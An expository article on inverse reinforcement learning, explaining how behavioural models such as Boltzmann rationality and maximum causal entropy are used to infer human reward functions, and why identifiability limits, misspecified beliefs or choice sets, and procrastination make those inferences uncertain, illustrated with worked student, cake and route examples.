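# Model and reality in learning human preferences from observed behaviour

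## How does a machine infer what a person wants from what the person does?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers what a person is trying to achieve from a record of what they do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each action in each situation, and a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. IRL instead starts with the behaviour and works out the reward function from it.

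The method exists because reward functions are often hard to write. One for chess is easy: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss. But as Rawat and Rust (2026) note in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of IRL and its counterpart in economics, reinforcement learning offers no guidance on which reward would teach a robot to scramble an egg. An engineer who cannot write that reward may still be able to record a cook and have the machine infer it. A more ambitious hope is that machines could learn what people want in general by observing ordinary life. Both uses require an assumption about how wants lead to actions, and any assumption simple enough to compute with simplifies how people actually behave.

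### The setting

IRL takes its description of the world from reinforcement learning, which usually uses a Markov decision process. For example, a student's situation on the evening before an exam is a *state*, and the two things the student could do, revise or watch a film, are *actions*. A *transition function* gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action. For simplicity, this example assumes that revising guarantees a pass and watching the film guarantees a fail.

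The *reward function*, R, assigns a number to each step. Say the film is worth 1 tonight, revising is worth 0 tonight, and passing is worth 2 tomorrow. A *discount factor*, γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards by multiplying a reward t steps away by γ to the power t. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its original value. A *policy* is a rule, possibly random, for choosing an action in each state.

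The quantity that ties these together is Q(s, a), the total discounted reward a person can expect from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible from then on. In symbols, it is the expected value of

R(s, a, s′) + γ · max Q(s′, a′),

where s′ is the next state and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. For the student, Q is 1 for the film and 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 for revising. A less patient student with γ = 0.4 gets only 0.8 from revising, and so prefers the film. The two students put the same values on films and exams, and they behave differently.

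An IRL method has three parts. The data are usually pairs of states and actions, which record where the person was and what the person did. The behavioural model is the assumed link from a reward function to a policy. The inference rule uses the data and the model to infer the reward function. Most work also takes the transition function as known. Steinhardt and Evans, writing about the method's practical pitfalls, find these assumptions reasonable for an expert parking a car, since sensors can log the controls and a simulator can supply the physics. The assumptions do not hold for a history book or a video of two pilots, where somebody must first decide what counts as an action.

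### From wants to actions

Most current algorithms use one of three behavioural models, which *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) calls standard. The simplest is *optimality*, which assumes that the person always takes an action with the highest Q. This is a strict assumption for human data, because if the student watches the film even once, every reward function under which revising was better drops to probability zero.

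*Boltzmann rationality* allows for mistakes. The probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its value:

P(a|s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′)),

where the sum runs over all the available actions. The number β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the choice is pure chance, and as β grows the model approaches optimality. With β = 2, the patient student revises with probability 0.83. Costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones, which seems right as a first approximation, and no action is ever impossible.

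The remaining standard model, *maximum causal entropy*, assumes that the person maximises reward plus a bonus, with weight α, for the policy's entropy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its choices. The solution has the same exponential form, with 1/α in place of β, but it uses a "soft" version of Q in which a state gains value from having several good ways onward, whereas ordinary Q counts only the best one. The two models make the same predictions for a single-step decision, but their predictions can differ over longer sequences.

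*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) compares two models of choice using three equally good routes between two places. At the first junction, a driver turns either onto a route with no further choices or onto a road that later forks in two. The Boltzmann model splits the traffic evenly at the junction and again at the fork, so the routes get 50%, 25% and 25%. The paper's entropy model gives each route a third. If real drivers do divide equally among the three, an analyst using the entropy model would correctly conclude that they are indifferent. An analyst using the Boltzmann model would expect only half of them to turn towards the fork. When two thirds do, the analyst would wrongly infer that those roads have some extra attraction.

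Rawat and Rust see no clear economic reason why anyone should value entropy, or randomness, in their own decisions. Skalse and Abate partly defend the entropy bonus. They argue that people with limited abilities tend to avoid plans that one slip can ruin, such as a slightly faster train journey with several tight connections, and that the bonus roughly captures this caution. This is plausible for travellers, but the same bonus may not fit the student or a person at a dinner table.

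### A guest and two slices of cake

A dinner guest takes the smaller of two slices of cake. A program that has a record of the dinner compares two reward functions. One assigns 1 to the smaller slice and 0 to the larger, and the other reverses these values. Nothing happens after the choice, so Q equals the reward. The program uses the Boltzmann model with β = 2.

The exponential of 2 is about 7.39, and the exponential of 0 is 1. A guest therefore takes the preferred slice with probability 7.39/8.39, or 0.88, and the other slice with probability 0.12. These are the likelihoods, meaning the probabilities of the observed choice under each reward function.

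The inference rule here is Bayes' theorem, which Ramachandran and Amir brought into IRL in 2007. It multiplies the prior probability of each reward function by the likelihood of the data under it, and then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. If the program starts with even odds, the probability that the guest prefers small slices becomes

(0.5 × 0.88) / (0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.12) = 0.88.

Each further dinner where the guest takes the small slice multiplies the odds by another 7.39. After three such dinners, the odds are about 403 to 1, a probability of 0.998.

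That is a lot of confidence to draw from three pieces of cake, and it rests wholly on the behavioural model. The same three dinners give quite different answers under other assumptions about how reliably guests take what they like:

| Behavioural model | After one dinner | After three dinners |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann, β = 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Boltzmann, β = 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| Boltzmann, β = 2 | 0.88 | 0.998 |
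| Optimality | 1 | 1 |

The prior matters much less than the behavioural model. Suppose the program starts at odds of nine to one against the guest preferring small slices, because most people like cake. One dinner at which the guest takes the small slice raises the probability to 0.45, and three raise it to 0.98. More data will correct a bad prior, so long as the prior does not rule out the truth, but it will not correct a fixed behavioural model, because the program applies the same formula to every new dinner. If guests of both tastes were equally likely to take the small slice, for instance out of politeness, three hundred dinners should leave the probability where it started, but the program would put it close to 1.

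Bayes' theorem is one of several inference rules. Maximum likelihood picks the single reward function that makes the data most probable. Margin methods look for a reward function under which the observed behaviour scores higher than every alternative by as much as possible. The choice of rule affects how the method represents uncertainty and how it breaks ties between reward functions. All of these rules still require a behavioural model.

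### Where the method came from

Economists have long inferred preferences from choices, an approach called revealed preference. In *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) relate IRL to that work but note that current research on eliciting preferences mostly deals with single decisions, while IRL deals with sequences in which an early action sets up a later one.

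Economists studied sequences of decisions first, though. In the 1970s Daniel McFadden developed statistical models of single choices in which each option has a value that the analyst can only partly observe. Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, extended the approach to decisions over time by studying Harold Zurcher, superintendent of maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Each month Zurcher had to decide whether to replace each bus's engine or keep it running. Replacement cost about $8,000 on average, but waiting risked a breakdown on the road. Rust used ten years of monthly records on 104 buses to estimate the costs that would make Zurcher's decisions optimal, including the customer goodwill that Zurcher thought a breakdown would lose. In a footnote Rust described this as solving the "inverse" of the usual problem, in which an analyst starts from the costs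 and derives the best replacement schedule.

Rust also gave reasons for believing the behavioural model in this case. Zurcher had over twenty years of experience, which gave him plenty of time to learn, and he had an incentive to get it right because he wanted to keep his job. Few later applications have comparable evidence about the people in their data.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) traces the machine-learning work on this question to a three-page conference abstract, Stuart Russell's *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998). In 2000, Andrew Ng and Russell set out the problem formally in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They gave three algorithms, two for the case where the whole policy is known and one for the more realistic case of a limited set of observed sequences. They also ran into the problem that many reward functions fit the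 same behaviour, and proposed margin rules for choosing among them. Ziebart and colleagues replaced those rules with maximum entropy in 2008. Their original version suited worlds where the outcome of each action is certain, such as road networks. In 2010, Ziebart and others extended it to worlds with uncertain outcomes, producing the maximum causal entropy model.

By then the two traditions had arrived at almost the same mathematics. In their August 2026 survey, Rust and Pranjal Rawat call maximum causal entropy IRL "nearly isomorphic" to the economists' dynamic discrete choice models under their usual assumptions. In the economic version, the person always chooses the best action, but each action's value includes a component that the person can see and the analyst cannot. If these hidden components follow the extreme value distribution, a bell-like curve, and are independent over time, the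 choices look random to the analyst, with exactly the exponential probabilities of the entropy model. The spread of the hidden components has the same role as α.

The formulas are the same, but they rest on different explanations of behaviour. Suppose a guest who prefers large slices takes a small one, which happens 12% of the time in the cake model. Under the Boltzmann reading that Ramachandran and Amir adopted, the guest made a mistake. On Rust's reading, the guest had a reason that nobody else at the table could see, perhaps a heavy lunch. We can't tell from the data which explanation is right, since both give the same probabilities in a single choice. The difference matters to anyone who wants to help, because they should correct a mistake but respect a choice made for a good reason.

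### Predicting, imitating and serving

People put an inferred reward function to three uses, and these make very different demands on it.

When the goal is prediction, a model succeeds if people go on to do what it forecasts. Ziebart and colleagues collected over 100,000 miles of satellite tracks from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and estimated how the drivers traded off features such as road type, speed and turns. On 7,403 trips held back for testing, the predicted route shared on average 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took. The figure was 72.4% for a model that always predicted the fastest route and 77.3% for the Boltzmann model. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) replaces the usual assumption that people plan indefinitely far ahead with a limited foresight that varies from moment to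 moment. This raised accuracy in predicting the next action from 55% to 65% among 52 participants in a simulated road crossing, and from 63% to 72% among 47 participants in a highway overtaking task. These gains would be just as useful for prediction if the inferred reward function bore no resemblance to anything the participants cared about.

In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng wanted a program to learn a task such as driving by imitating an expert. They assumed that the expert's reward was a weighted sum of known features. Suppose the features are miles of motorway and number of left turns. If the program's trips contain the same average amounts of each as the expert's trips, both earn the same average reward, whatever the weights are. The program can therefore match the expert's average reward without finding out whether the expert dislikes left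 turns or merely puts up with them. The inferred reward is a tool for producing the behaviour, and it is often more compact than a list of what to do in every state.

Serving a person is different, because the machine chooses outcomes on the person's behalf and is judged by what the person wants. Skalse and Abate make the same distinction: an imitator can work even if it infers the wrong motives, but a method meant to understand someone's preferences has to capture them as faithfully as possible. Stuart Russell has proposed IRL as a way for AI systems to learn human values, and Steinhardt and Evans consider it for that purpose. They stress that nobody ever observes the values themselves. An observer can detect a wrong forecast when the person does something else, but may never detect a mistake about the person's motives.

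A single study can move from predicting behaviour to judging people's welfare without much notice. Rawat and Rust describe a study of the Danish car market that estimated buyers' preferences under high taxes on new cars, then calculated the effects of cutting those taxes and raising the tax on petrol. Its forecasts of revenue and emissions go beyond past behaviour, so they depend more on the estimated preferences being accurate than forecasts for an unchanged market would. They are still predictions that sales figures could eventually confirm or refute. The study also found that most citizens would be better off, which sales figures cannot check because it depends on whether the estimated preferences are what Danes actually want.

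In the cake example too, a program that forecasts the guest's fourth dinner will probably be right, and a robot that copies the guest's table manners will behave acceptably, whether or not the guest likes small slices. But when a household assistant cuts a slice for the guest to eat alone at home, the right size depends on that preference. After three dinners, the assistant will cut a small slice with a confidence of 0.998.

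## Can behaviour alone settle what someone wants?

The program at the dinner table had only two reward functions to compare, so each small slice was evidence for one and against the other. If the program had to consider every possible reward function, many of them would fit even a complete record of behaviour. This is a problem of *identifiability*, which is whether unlimited data of a given kind would single out one answer. In a 2025 doctoral thesis, Joar Skalse explains the problem informally by saying that people can have several reasons for doing the same thing.

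Some of this ambiguity remains even when the analyst knows exactly how a person's wants lead to actions, and there is much more when the analyst has to work that out too.

### Revising for the grade or for its own sake

The patient student from earlier values the film at 1 and a pass at 2, and has a Q of 1.8 for revising and 1 for the film. Under the maximum causal entropy model with α = 1, this student revises on 69% of such evenings. Suppose the analyst knows this percentage exactly, along with the model, α and γ.

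Another student might enjoy revising, at a value of 1.8, and not care about passing at all. Q is again 1.8 for revising and 1 for the film, so this student also revises on 69% of evenings, and we could not tell the two students apart however many evenings we observed.

Then the school announces that everyone will pass. The student who wants the grade can now watch the film and still pass, which is worth 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 against 1.8 for revising, so this student revises on only 27% of evenings. The student who enjoys revising revises as often as before. An assistant planning the evening should put the film on for the first student and get the books out for the second.

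The general recipe for building such look-alikes is *potential-based shaping*. Choose any number h(s) for each state, and define a new reward function

r_h(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[h(s′)] − h(s),

where E is the average over the next states s′ that action a may lead to. On average, the bonus γh(s′) for entering a state cancels against the −h(s′) that the person pays on the following step. The only term left over is −h for the state where the person started, which no action can change. Q therefore falls by h(s) for every action in state s. The gaps between actions stay the same, and so does the behaviour. Setting h to 2 for the pass and 0 everywhere else turns the student who wants the grade into the student who enjoys revising.

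One member of this family requires no thought about the student's wants at all. It sets the reward of each action to the logarithm of how often the person takes it:

r′(s, a) = log π(a|s).

This always fits, whatever the behaviour. The entropy model gives each state a soft value, which at α = 1 is the logarithm of the sum of exp Q over the actions. If that value is 0 everywhere, then Q is log π. The exponentials of Q are then the action probabilities, which sum to 1, and log 1 is 0, as assumed. The model therefore reproduces the behaviour exactly, by treating the student as liking whatever the student usually does. Rawat and Rust use this example to show that a perfect fit can come with the wrong reward.

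| Reward function | Film | Revising | Passing | Revises now | Revises if everyone passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants the grade | 1 | 0 | 2 | 69% | 27% |
| Enjoys revising | 1 | 1.8 | 0 | 69% | 69% |
| Log-policy | −1.17 | −0.37 | 0 | 69% | 69% |

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that under the entropy model, for any behaviour and any choice of one value per state, exactly one reward function yields both. The family of reward functions that fit a given behaviour therefore has one member for each choice of values. Counting unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions there are n × k rewards to find, but the action probabilities in each state must sum to 1, so behaviour supplies only n × (k − 1) independent numbers. That leaves n numbers free, one for each state. The stricter assumption of perfect optimality makes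 the ambiguity worse, since a person who cares about nothing behaves optimally whatever they do.

Shaping can also be harmless. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 that if the bonus depends on the state a person actually reaches, the best policies stay the same in every environment. The student, for example, would get a bonus for reaching a pass by any route. Once everyone passes, the film-watcher gets the bonus too, and the assistant correctly puts the film on. The assistant goes wrong when the analyst attaches the bonus to revising instead, because revising used to lead to a pass. In the original records, revising and passing always occurred together, so the analyst could not tell which the student valued.

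Rawat and Rust describe a simulation by Fu and colleagues in which a four-legged robot "ant" learned to walk from demonstrations before the experimenters disabled two of its legs. The ant failed completely with a method whose learned reward had absorbed the workings of the original body, but it developed a new crawling gait with a method that learned a separate shaping term and then discarded it. The theoretical guarantee for the second method holds only if each action's outcome is certain and rewards depend on states alone. An analyst who assumed that the student's rewards depended on states alone would have ruled out a love of revising before looking at any data.

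### Two ways to remove the ambiguity

Behaviour leaves one number per state undetermined, but an analyst can supply it. Economists do this with an *anchor action*, whose reward they take as known. The ratio of two actions' probabilities gives the difference between their Q values, so once the anchor fixes one Q value in a state, these differences give the others, and the Q values together give the rewards.

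The answer then depends on the anchor. In the student's case, suppose the analyst takes it as known that the film is worth 1 and failing is worth 0. Revising then comes out at 0 if the analyst assumes that passing is worth 2, and at 1.8 if the analyst assumes that passing is worth 0. Both answers fit the records perfectly, but only one still holds after the school's announcement.

Some anchors are easier to believe than others. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study by Lee and colleagues of serialised fiction, in which readers decide after each episode whether to read on or stop. The study sets the reward of stopping to zero, so the reward of each episode is measured relative to stopping. This seems reasonable for comparing pricing schemes, as the study does. It would be less safe as a description of what readers want, since stopping is probably worth more at midnight, when the reader can sleep,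 than at noon.

The alternative is to watch people under changed conditions. Cao and colleagues prove that an analyst who observes behaviour under the same reward function in two sufficiently different environments, or at two different discount factors, can determine the reward function up to a constant that doesn't affect behaviour. In the student's case, let x be the value of revising minus the value of the film, and y the value of passing minus the value of failing. The analyst learns from ordinary evenings that x + 0.9y = 0.8, and from evenings after the school's announcement that x = −1, because the student then passes either way. So y = 2, which means the student works for the grade. The analyst could also have got a second equation from a less patient student with the same values and γ = 0.4.

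Cao and colleagues point out, however, that when the environments are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated behaviour turn into large errors in the reward. Suppose that instead of passing everyone, the school passes only 5% of film-watchers. The student would then revise on 67% of evenings. An analyst who measures 65% will conclude that passing is worth 4, and one who measures 69% will conclude that it is worth nothing. Telling these apart would take thousands of evenings, far more than a student's exams could provide.

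The theorem also requires that a person's wants stay the same while the environment changes. This is plausible for taxi drivers facing a closed road. But a student who hears that everyone will pass may start to care less about passing, and then the two equations describe different wants. A person observed in several groups may likewise want different things in each.

### Predictions that survive

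An analyst who only wants to forecast behaviour may not need to resolve the ambiguity. Suppose the school keeps its grading the same and pays students a sum worth 0.5 for each evening of revision. The advantage of revising rises from 0.8 to 1.3, so the student revises on 79% of evenings. The forecast is the same for the student who wants the grade and the student who enjoys revising, because the payment adds the same amount to both.

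In *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021) give a general method for checking which forecasts have this property. The method also covers more complex changes, such as removing an option. They apply it to firms entering and leaving a market and to farmers choosing how to use land. In both cases, they find that only some questions can be answered from behaviour.

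Even when behaviour cannot settle on one answer, it may still narrow the answer to a range. *Partial Identification and Inference for Dynamic Models and Counterfactuals*, by Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues, calculates the tightest limits that data and assumptions place on future behaviour and average welfare. An analyst who assumes only that revising is worth between 0 and 1.8 could say that the student will revise on between 27% and 69% of evenings after the school's announcement. This range doesn't overstate what the analyst knows, but it may be too wide to be of much use.

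This work leaves the reward function itself unknown. It is useful to a ministry forecasting land use, but less so to the designer of a household assistant, who can't tell in advance which changes the assistant will face. It also takes the behavioural model as given, and nobody knows that model for real people.

### When the behavioural model is unknown as well

Suppose a guest always takes the smaller slice. The guest may like small slices and be good at getting what they like. They may like large slices but reliably pick the one they like less. Or they may want nothing at all and take small slices out of habit. The guest would behave identically at every dinner in all three cases, so watching more dinners wouldn't show which explanation is right.

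Mindermann and Armstrong (2018) turned this observation into a theorem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function and a *planner*, their word for a behavioural model that turns any reward function into a policy. To make the task as easy as possible, they assume the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation. The observer then looks for a planner and a reward function that together produce that behaviour.

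Any reward function is compatible with the observed behaviour, because some planner would produce that behaviour from it, even if only the planner that ignores its reward function and always outputs the same behaviour. Observing more environments helped with the student, but it doesn't help here, because the observer already knows the behaviour in all of them. Regret is the value that the person loses because the machine acted on the wrong preferences. If nothing is assumed about the planner, then for any policy the machine adopts, some reward function that fits the person would give that policy at least half of the worst possible regret.

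Results of this kind are common in machine learning, and people usually don't worry much about them. Infinitely many curves pass through any set of points, for example, and scientists get by with a preference for simple ones. Mindermann and Armstrong spend most of their paper arguing that the same preference won't pick out the sensible account of the guest.

They measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the thing. A string of a million nines has low complexity because a short program can print it, whereas a million random digits have high complexity because the program has to contain the digits.

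1. Take any planner and reward function that fit the person. Applying one to the other gives the person's behaviour, and the instruction to do so is short. So no fitting pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
2. From the behaviour, a few more lines of program produce a pair that nobody would accept. One such pair has a reward of zero everywhere and a planner that simply outputs the behaviour. Another has a planner that grabs the highest immediate reward and a reward function that pays 1 for doing whatever the person does, which is the log-policy trick again.
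3. These absurd pairs are therefore about as simple as any fitting pair can be.
4. Given any pair at all, including the right one, put a minus sign in front of both the reward function and the planner. The new person wants the opposite and pursues it backwards, so the behaviour is the same. The program is longer by a few symbols at most.
5. The pair that people would consider reasonable is probably a good deal more complex than the absurd ones.

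They prove the first four steps for any programming language in which the basic operations are short. Some such condition is necessary, because anyone can design a language in which the right answer has the shortest code. The fifth step is a conjecture. They support it by arguing that a reasonable account has to specify the size of every human bias for each person. In one experiment, for example, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. They add that thinkers have looked for a simple theory of human rationality for thousands of years without finding one.

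The conjecture is the weakest part of the argument. The reasonable account is complex, but so is human behaviour, so this does not show that the account is more complex than the alternatives. If wants and habits of thought produce the behaviour, the shortest program for the behaviour may already contain them, and extracting them would take little extra code. Few physicists would accept a similar argument that the laws of nature cannot be separated from the initial state of the universe because "everything happens as it does" is a law of a sort.

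The minus signs in step 4 do not depend on the conjecture, and they are enough for the main conclusion. Control engineers describe machines as minimising a cost where other researchers describe them as maximising a reward, and neither description is simpler. The choice is harmless as long as the two parts stay together. But if an assistant takes the reward function out and maximises it with the wrong sign, it will serve the guest what the guest least wants.

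### Why better prediction does not solve it

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, reaches a similar conclusion in the essay *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, without relying on complexity. His "easy" problem gives the machine unlimited computing power and a table listing what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The task is to find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants, which Christiano considers a wide-open problem.

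If the aim is for a machine to do a task as well as an expert, a more accurate model of the expert is always better. But a perfect model would also reproduce the expert's mistakes. To do better than the expert, the machine needs to know which parts of the behaviour are mistakes, and that information comes entirely from the assumed model of error, which Christiano calls "the main affair". Ordinary machine learning cannot supply this model of error, because its models are chosen by how well they predict behaviour, and a model that treats the small slice as the guest's mistake predicts exactly as well as one that treats it as the guest's wish.

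Christiano concedes that a simple model of error can be about right in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another. The method's record so far fits this. Pittsburgh's taxi drivers mostly wanted to get to their destinations, which was clear without a theory of human irrationality. Christiano doubts that the same approach would work for designing a city or running a company, where people disagree about what counts as a mistake. Christiano also allows that cognitive scientists may one day conclude that this question was not well defined.

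### What people assume about each other

Yet people routinely work out what others want, and often agree about it. A host who sees a guest take the small slice does not consider that the guest might be trying to avoid happiness. Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem applies to human observers too, so they conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from watching behaviour. These *normative assumptions*, as they call them, are beliefs about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational. A machine with the same assumptions could presumably infer what people want too.

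I think this is the most hopeful reply in practice, but it grants the theorem's main claim, since it needs shared assumptions to settle what behaviour alone cannot.

Agreement does not guarantee accuracy either. Mindermann and Armstrong cite a study by Joan Miller in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. They also cite a study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky in which people disagreed about which choice in a puzzle was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side.

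A different reply is that some normative assumptions are uncontroversial. Hardly anyone would object to the assumption that people do not consistently pursue the opposite of what they want, and it rules out explanations that depend on minus signs. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) uses a more precise assumption of this sort. It needs no detailed model of error, only a limit on how far each person falls short of the best possible result. Each person's behaviour then rules out every reward function under which that person would have done worse than the limit allows. The method keeps all the remaining reward functions, and adding another person can shrink this set but never enlarge it. Several mediocre demonstrators with different weaknesses can together reveal a good deal about what a perfect one would do.

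This reply still requires somebody to supply the limits, and observing behaviour cannot show whether they are correct. If a limit is too strict, the method may rule out the true reward function. Even with correct limits, a reward function that values everything equally always remains possible, because any behaviour is optimal under it. The method therefore needs a further rule for choosing among the remaining reward functions.

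The uncontroversial assumptions are also too weak to settle many cases. They rule out the guest who always pursues the opposite of what they want, but they don't explain why a student watches the film every evening and fails the exam. The student may care little about tomorrow, or may care a great deal and keep putting the work off. An assistant that hides the remote control would be meddling in the first case and helping in the second.

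## What do the standard models leave out about a single person?

The three standard behavioural models all describe a person who knows the situation, chooses among the options the analyst has listed, and sticks to the same wants and plans. None of them fits a student who means to revise but keeps putting it off. Real people depart from the models in systematic ways, and Boltzmann rationality does not cover these departures because it allows only for random mistakes. This is called *misspecification*, meaning the process that produced the behaviour lies outside the set of models the analyst is considering.

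A misspecified model still produces estimates, but they may be wrong. Steinhardt, in *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, imagines an analyst inferring people's tastes from the drinks they buy. People prefer cold drinks on warm days, but the records leave out the temperature. If something that is recorded, such as a discount on crisps, happens to coincide with warm weather, the analyst may conclude that it makes people want cold drinks. Or the estimated values of hot and cold drinks may move closer together, so that switching between them looks random. Leaving out part of how a person thinks distorts the estimated tastes in much the same way as leaving out the temperature.

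### What the person knows

Suppose someone walks to a café that has already closed. Steinhardt and Evans point out that if a method assumes the person knew it was closed, it can't explain the trip by a wish for coffee, so it will infer some other preference, such as a liking for walks. An assistant relying on this inference might suggest a more scenic route, when the person only needed to know the opening hours.

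An observer sees neither beliefs nor wants directly, and a single action can fit several combinations of the two. Someone who takes a drug that is widely known to be ineffective may think it works, have picked up the wrong pill, or want the side effects. Forgetting can also look like a preference. If a person keeps forgetting their passwords, a program that infers goals from key presses might treat resetting passwords as something the person enjoys.

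False beliefs also affect the feedback people give when training a robot. Gong and Zhang (2020) note in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?* that earlier methods assume the person correctly understands how the robot's world works. If someone wrongly believes a robot can climb stairs, they will give it a bad mark for taking the ramp, and the method will infer that they dislike ramps.

Uncertainty can make inference easier, though, if the analyst knows what the person knew. Someone who takes an umbrella when the chance of rain is 30%, but not when it is 20%, must consider getting wet between 3.3 and 5 times as bad as carrying the umbrella. This calculation fails if the person saw a different forecast from the one the analyst used. When rain is certain or impossible, almost everyone makes the same choice, so the analyst learns very little. In *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference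 Learning* (2021), Cassidy Laidlaw and Stuart Russell prove that uncertain yes-or-no decisions can reveal exactly how a person weighs one kind of mistake against the other, even when the person does not decide optimally.

### What the person could have done

An observer also has to assume which other actions the person could have taken. If the model includes an action that was impossible, it will count that action as one the person rejected.

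*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper buying peanuts. The shop sells an expensive pack with flashy packaging and a cheaper, duller pack with more peanuts. The shopper notices only the flashy one and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. With the numbers from the cake example, one purchase would raise the probability that the shopper has these preferences from 0.5 to 0.88. It should have stayed at 0.5, because a shopper who sees only one pack will buy it whichever pack they would have preferred.

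Freedman and colleagues used simulations to find out which errors about a person's *choice set*, the options the person actually chose from, do the most harm. A simulated person crossed a grid containing lava, with a reward that depended on how much lava the route crossed, how long it took and whether it reached a goal worth 2. The person took the best route in their choice set, and a robot inferred the reward function from that route. They then compared a robot that assumed the wrong choice set with one that knew the right one. The loss is how much worse the first robot did by the person's true reward, averaged over 24 randomly generated cases for each kind of error.

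| Options the robot assumed | Could the person take the best route? | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Too few | Yes | 0.04 |
| Too many | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some missing, some extra | Yes | −0.001 |
| Too many | No | 0.23 |
| Some missing, some extra | No | 2.06 |

The median loss was zero for every kind of error, so a wrong choice set often made no difference to how well the robot did. When the person could take the best route, assuming too few options made the robot do slightly worse, and assuming too many made it do better by the same amount. The person picks the best route from either set, so swapping the two sets turns a loss into a gain of the same size. If both cases are equally likely, the expected loss is zero.

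The most harmful error occurs when the robot both overlooks an option the person had and assumes options they didn't have. Suppose the person can take only two routes, both bad, and picks the one with slightly less lava. The robot doesn't know about the worse route and wrongly assumes that several better ones were available. The person then seems to have chosen the longest route with the most lava, so the robot infers that they like lava and long journeys. A few disastrous cases account for much of the high average loss, and the worst had a loss of 24.7.

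Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large choice set, so that the robot is less likely to overlook something the person could have done. But this would not have helped with the peanuts, where the robot's mistake was to include a pack that the shopper never noticed. It also would not have helped in their one test with a realistic human bias, where the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, because people tend to think of a goal as the place to stop. The robot assumed that the person had also considered a route that avoided the lava altogether, and this extra option caused a loss of 0.67.

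Some behaviour may not be a choice. If someone attacks a pilot and the pilot hits back by reflex, it is debatable whether the blow is evidence about the pilot's values. Steinhardt and Evans warn that a program that automatically labels actions in videos would either count such a blow as a choice or not, without anyone having considered the question.

### Putting things off

Steinhardt and Evans also describe Alice, who has nine days to do a tedious task such as writing a paper. Doing the work lowers her utility by 1, finishing it brings a reward, and each day of delay lowers her utility slightly. Alice does the task on the ninth day, whereas a perfectly rational person would do it on the first day if it was worth doing and never otherwise.

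They applied Bayesian inference to Alice's behaviour using two models, one of which assumed that she chose optimally apart from an unknown amount of random noise. After six days of waiting, this model gave a very high probability that finishing was worth less to Alice than the effort. When she finished on the last day, the estimated reward returned to roughly its starting value, because the model could fit the whole sequence only by treating her choices as very noisy, so after nine days of observation the analyst would know hardly more about what Alice wanted than at the start.

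The other model allowed for *hyperbolic discounting*, which divides the value of something d days away by 1 + kd, where k measures impatience. With k = 1, a person prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, because $110 tomorrow is worth only $55 to them today. But they prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, and they will change their mind when the thirtieth day comes. This reversal cannot happen with the discount factor γ used so far, because γ shrinks value by the same proportion for every day of waiting.

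Hyperbolic discounting can explain Alice's behaviour even if she cares a lot about the task. Suppose k = 1 and she receives a reward of 5 three days after doing the work. If we ignore the tiny penalty for delay, working today is worth 5/4 − 1 = 0.25 to her, and working tomorrow is worth 5/5 − 1/2 = 0.5, so she waits. The next day the calculation is the same, and she waits again. On the ninth day she can no longer postpone the work, and 0.25 is better than nothing, so she does it. When the model allowed for this kind of discounting, it never assigned a high probability to Alice not caring.

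In this example, Alice wrongly expects every day that she will do the work tomorrow. Economists call such a person *naive*, and call a person who foresees their own change of mind *sophisticated*. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) built a model that allows for both types and infers preferences, beliefs and discounting together. They tested it on a simulated person choosing where to eat. A naive person might take the shortest route to a vegetarian café, pass a donut shop and give in to temptation. A sophisticated person might take a longer route to avoid the donut shop.

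In one test the person ate donuts on two trips and took the longer route to the café on a third. A model without time inconsistency inferred a preference for donuts and treated the café trip as noise. The full model gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café, because the detour makes sense for someone who is trying to resist donuts. When Evans and colleagues showed the same three trips to 50 people, 54% said the person preferred the café. The margin of error was 7 percentage points, so opinion may have been evenly split, but the respondents clearly weren't just counting visits.

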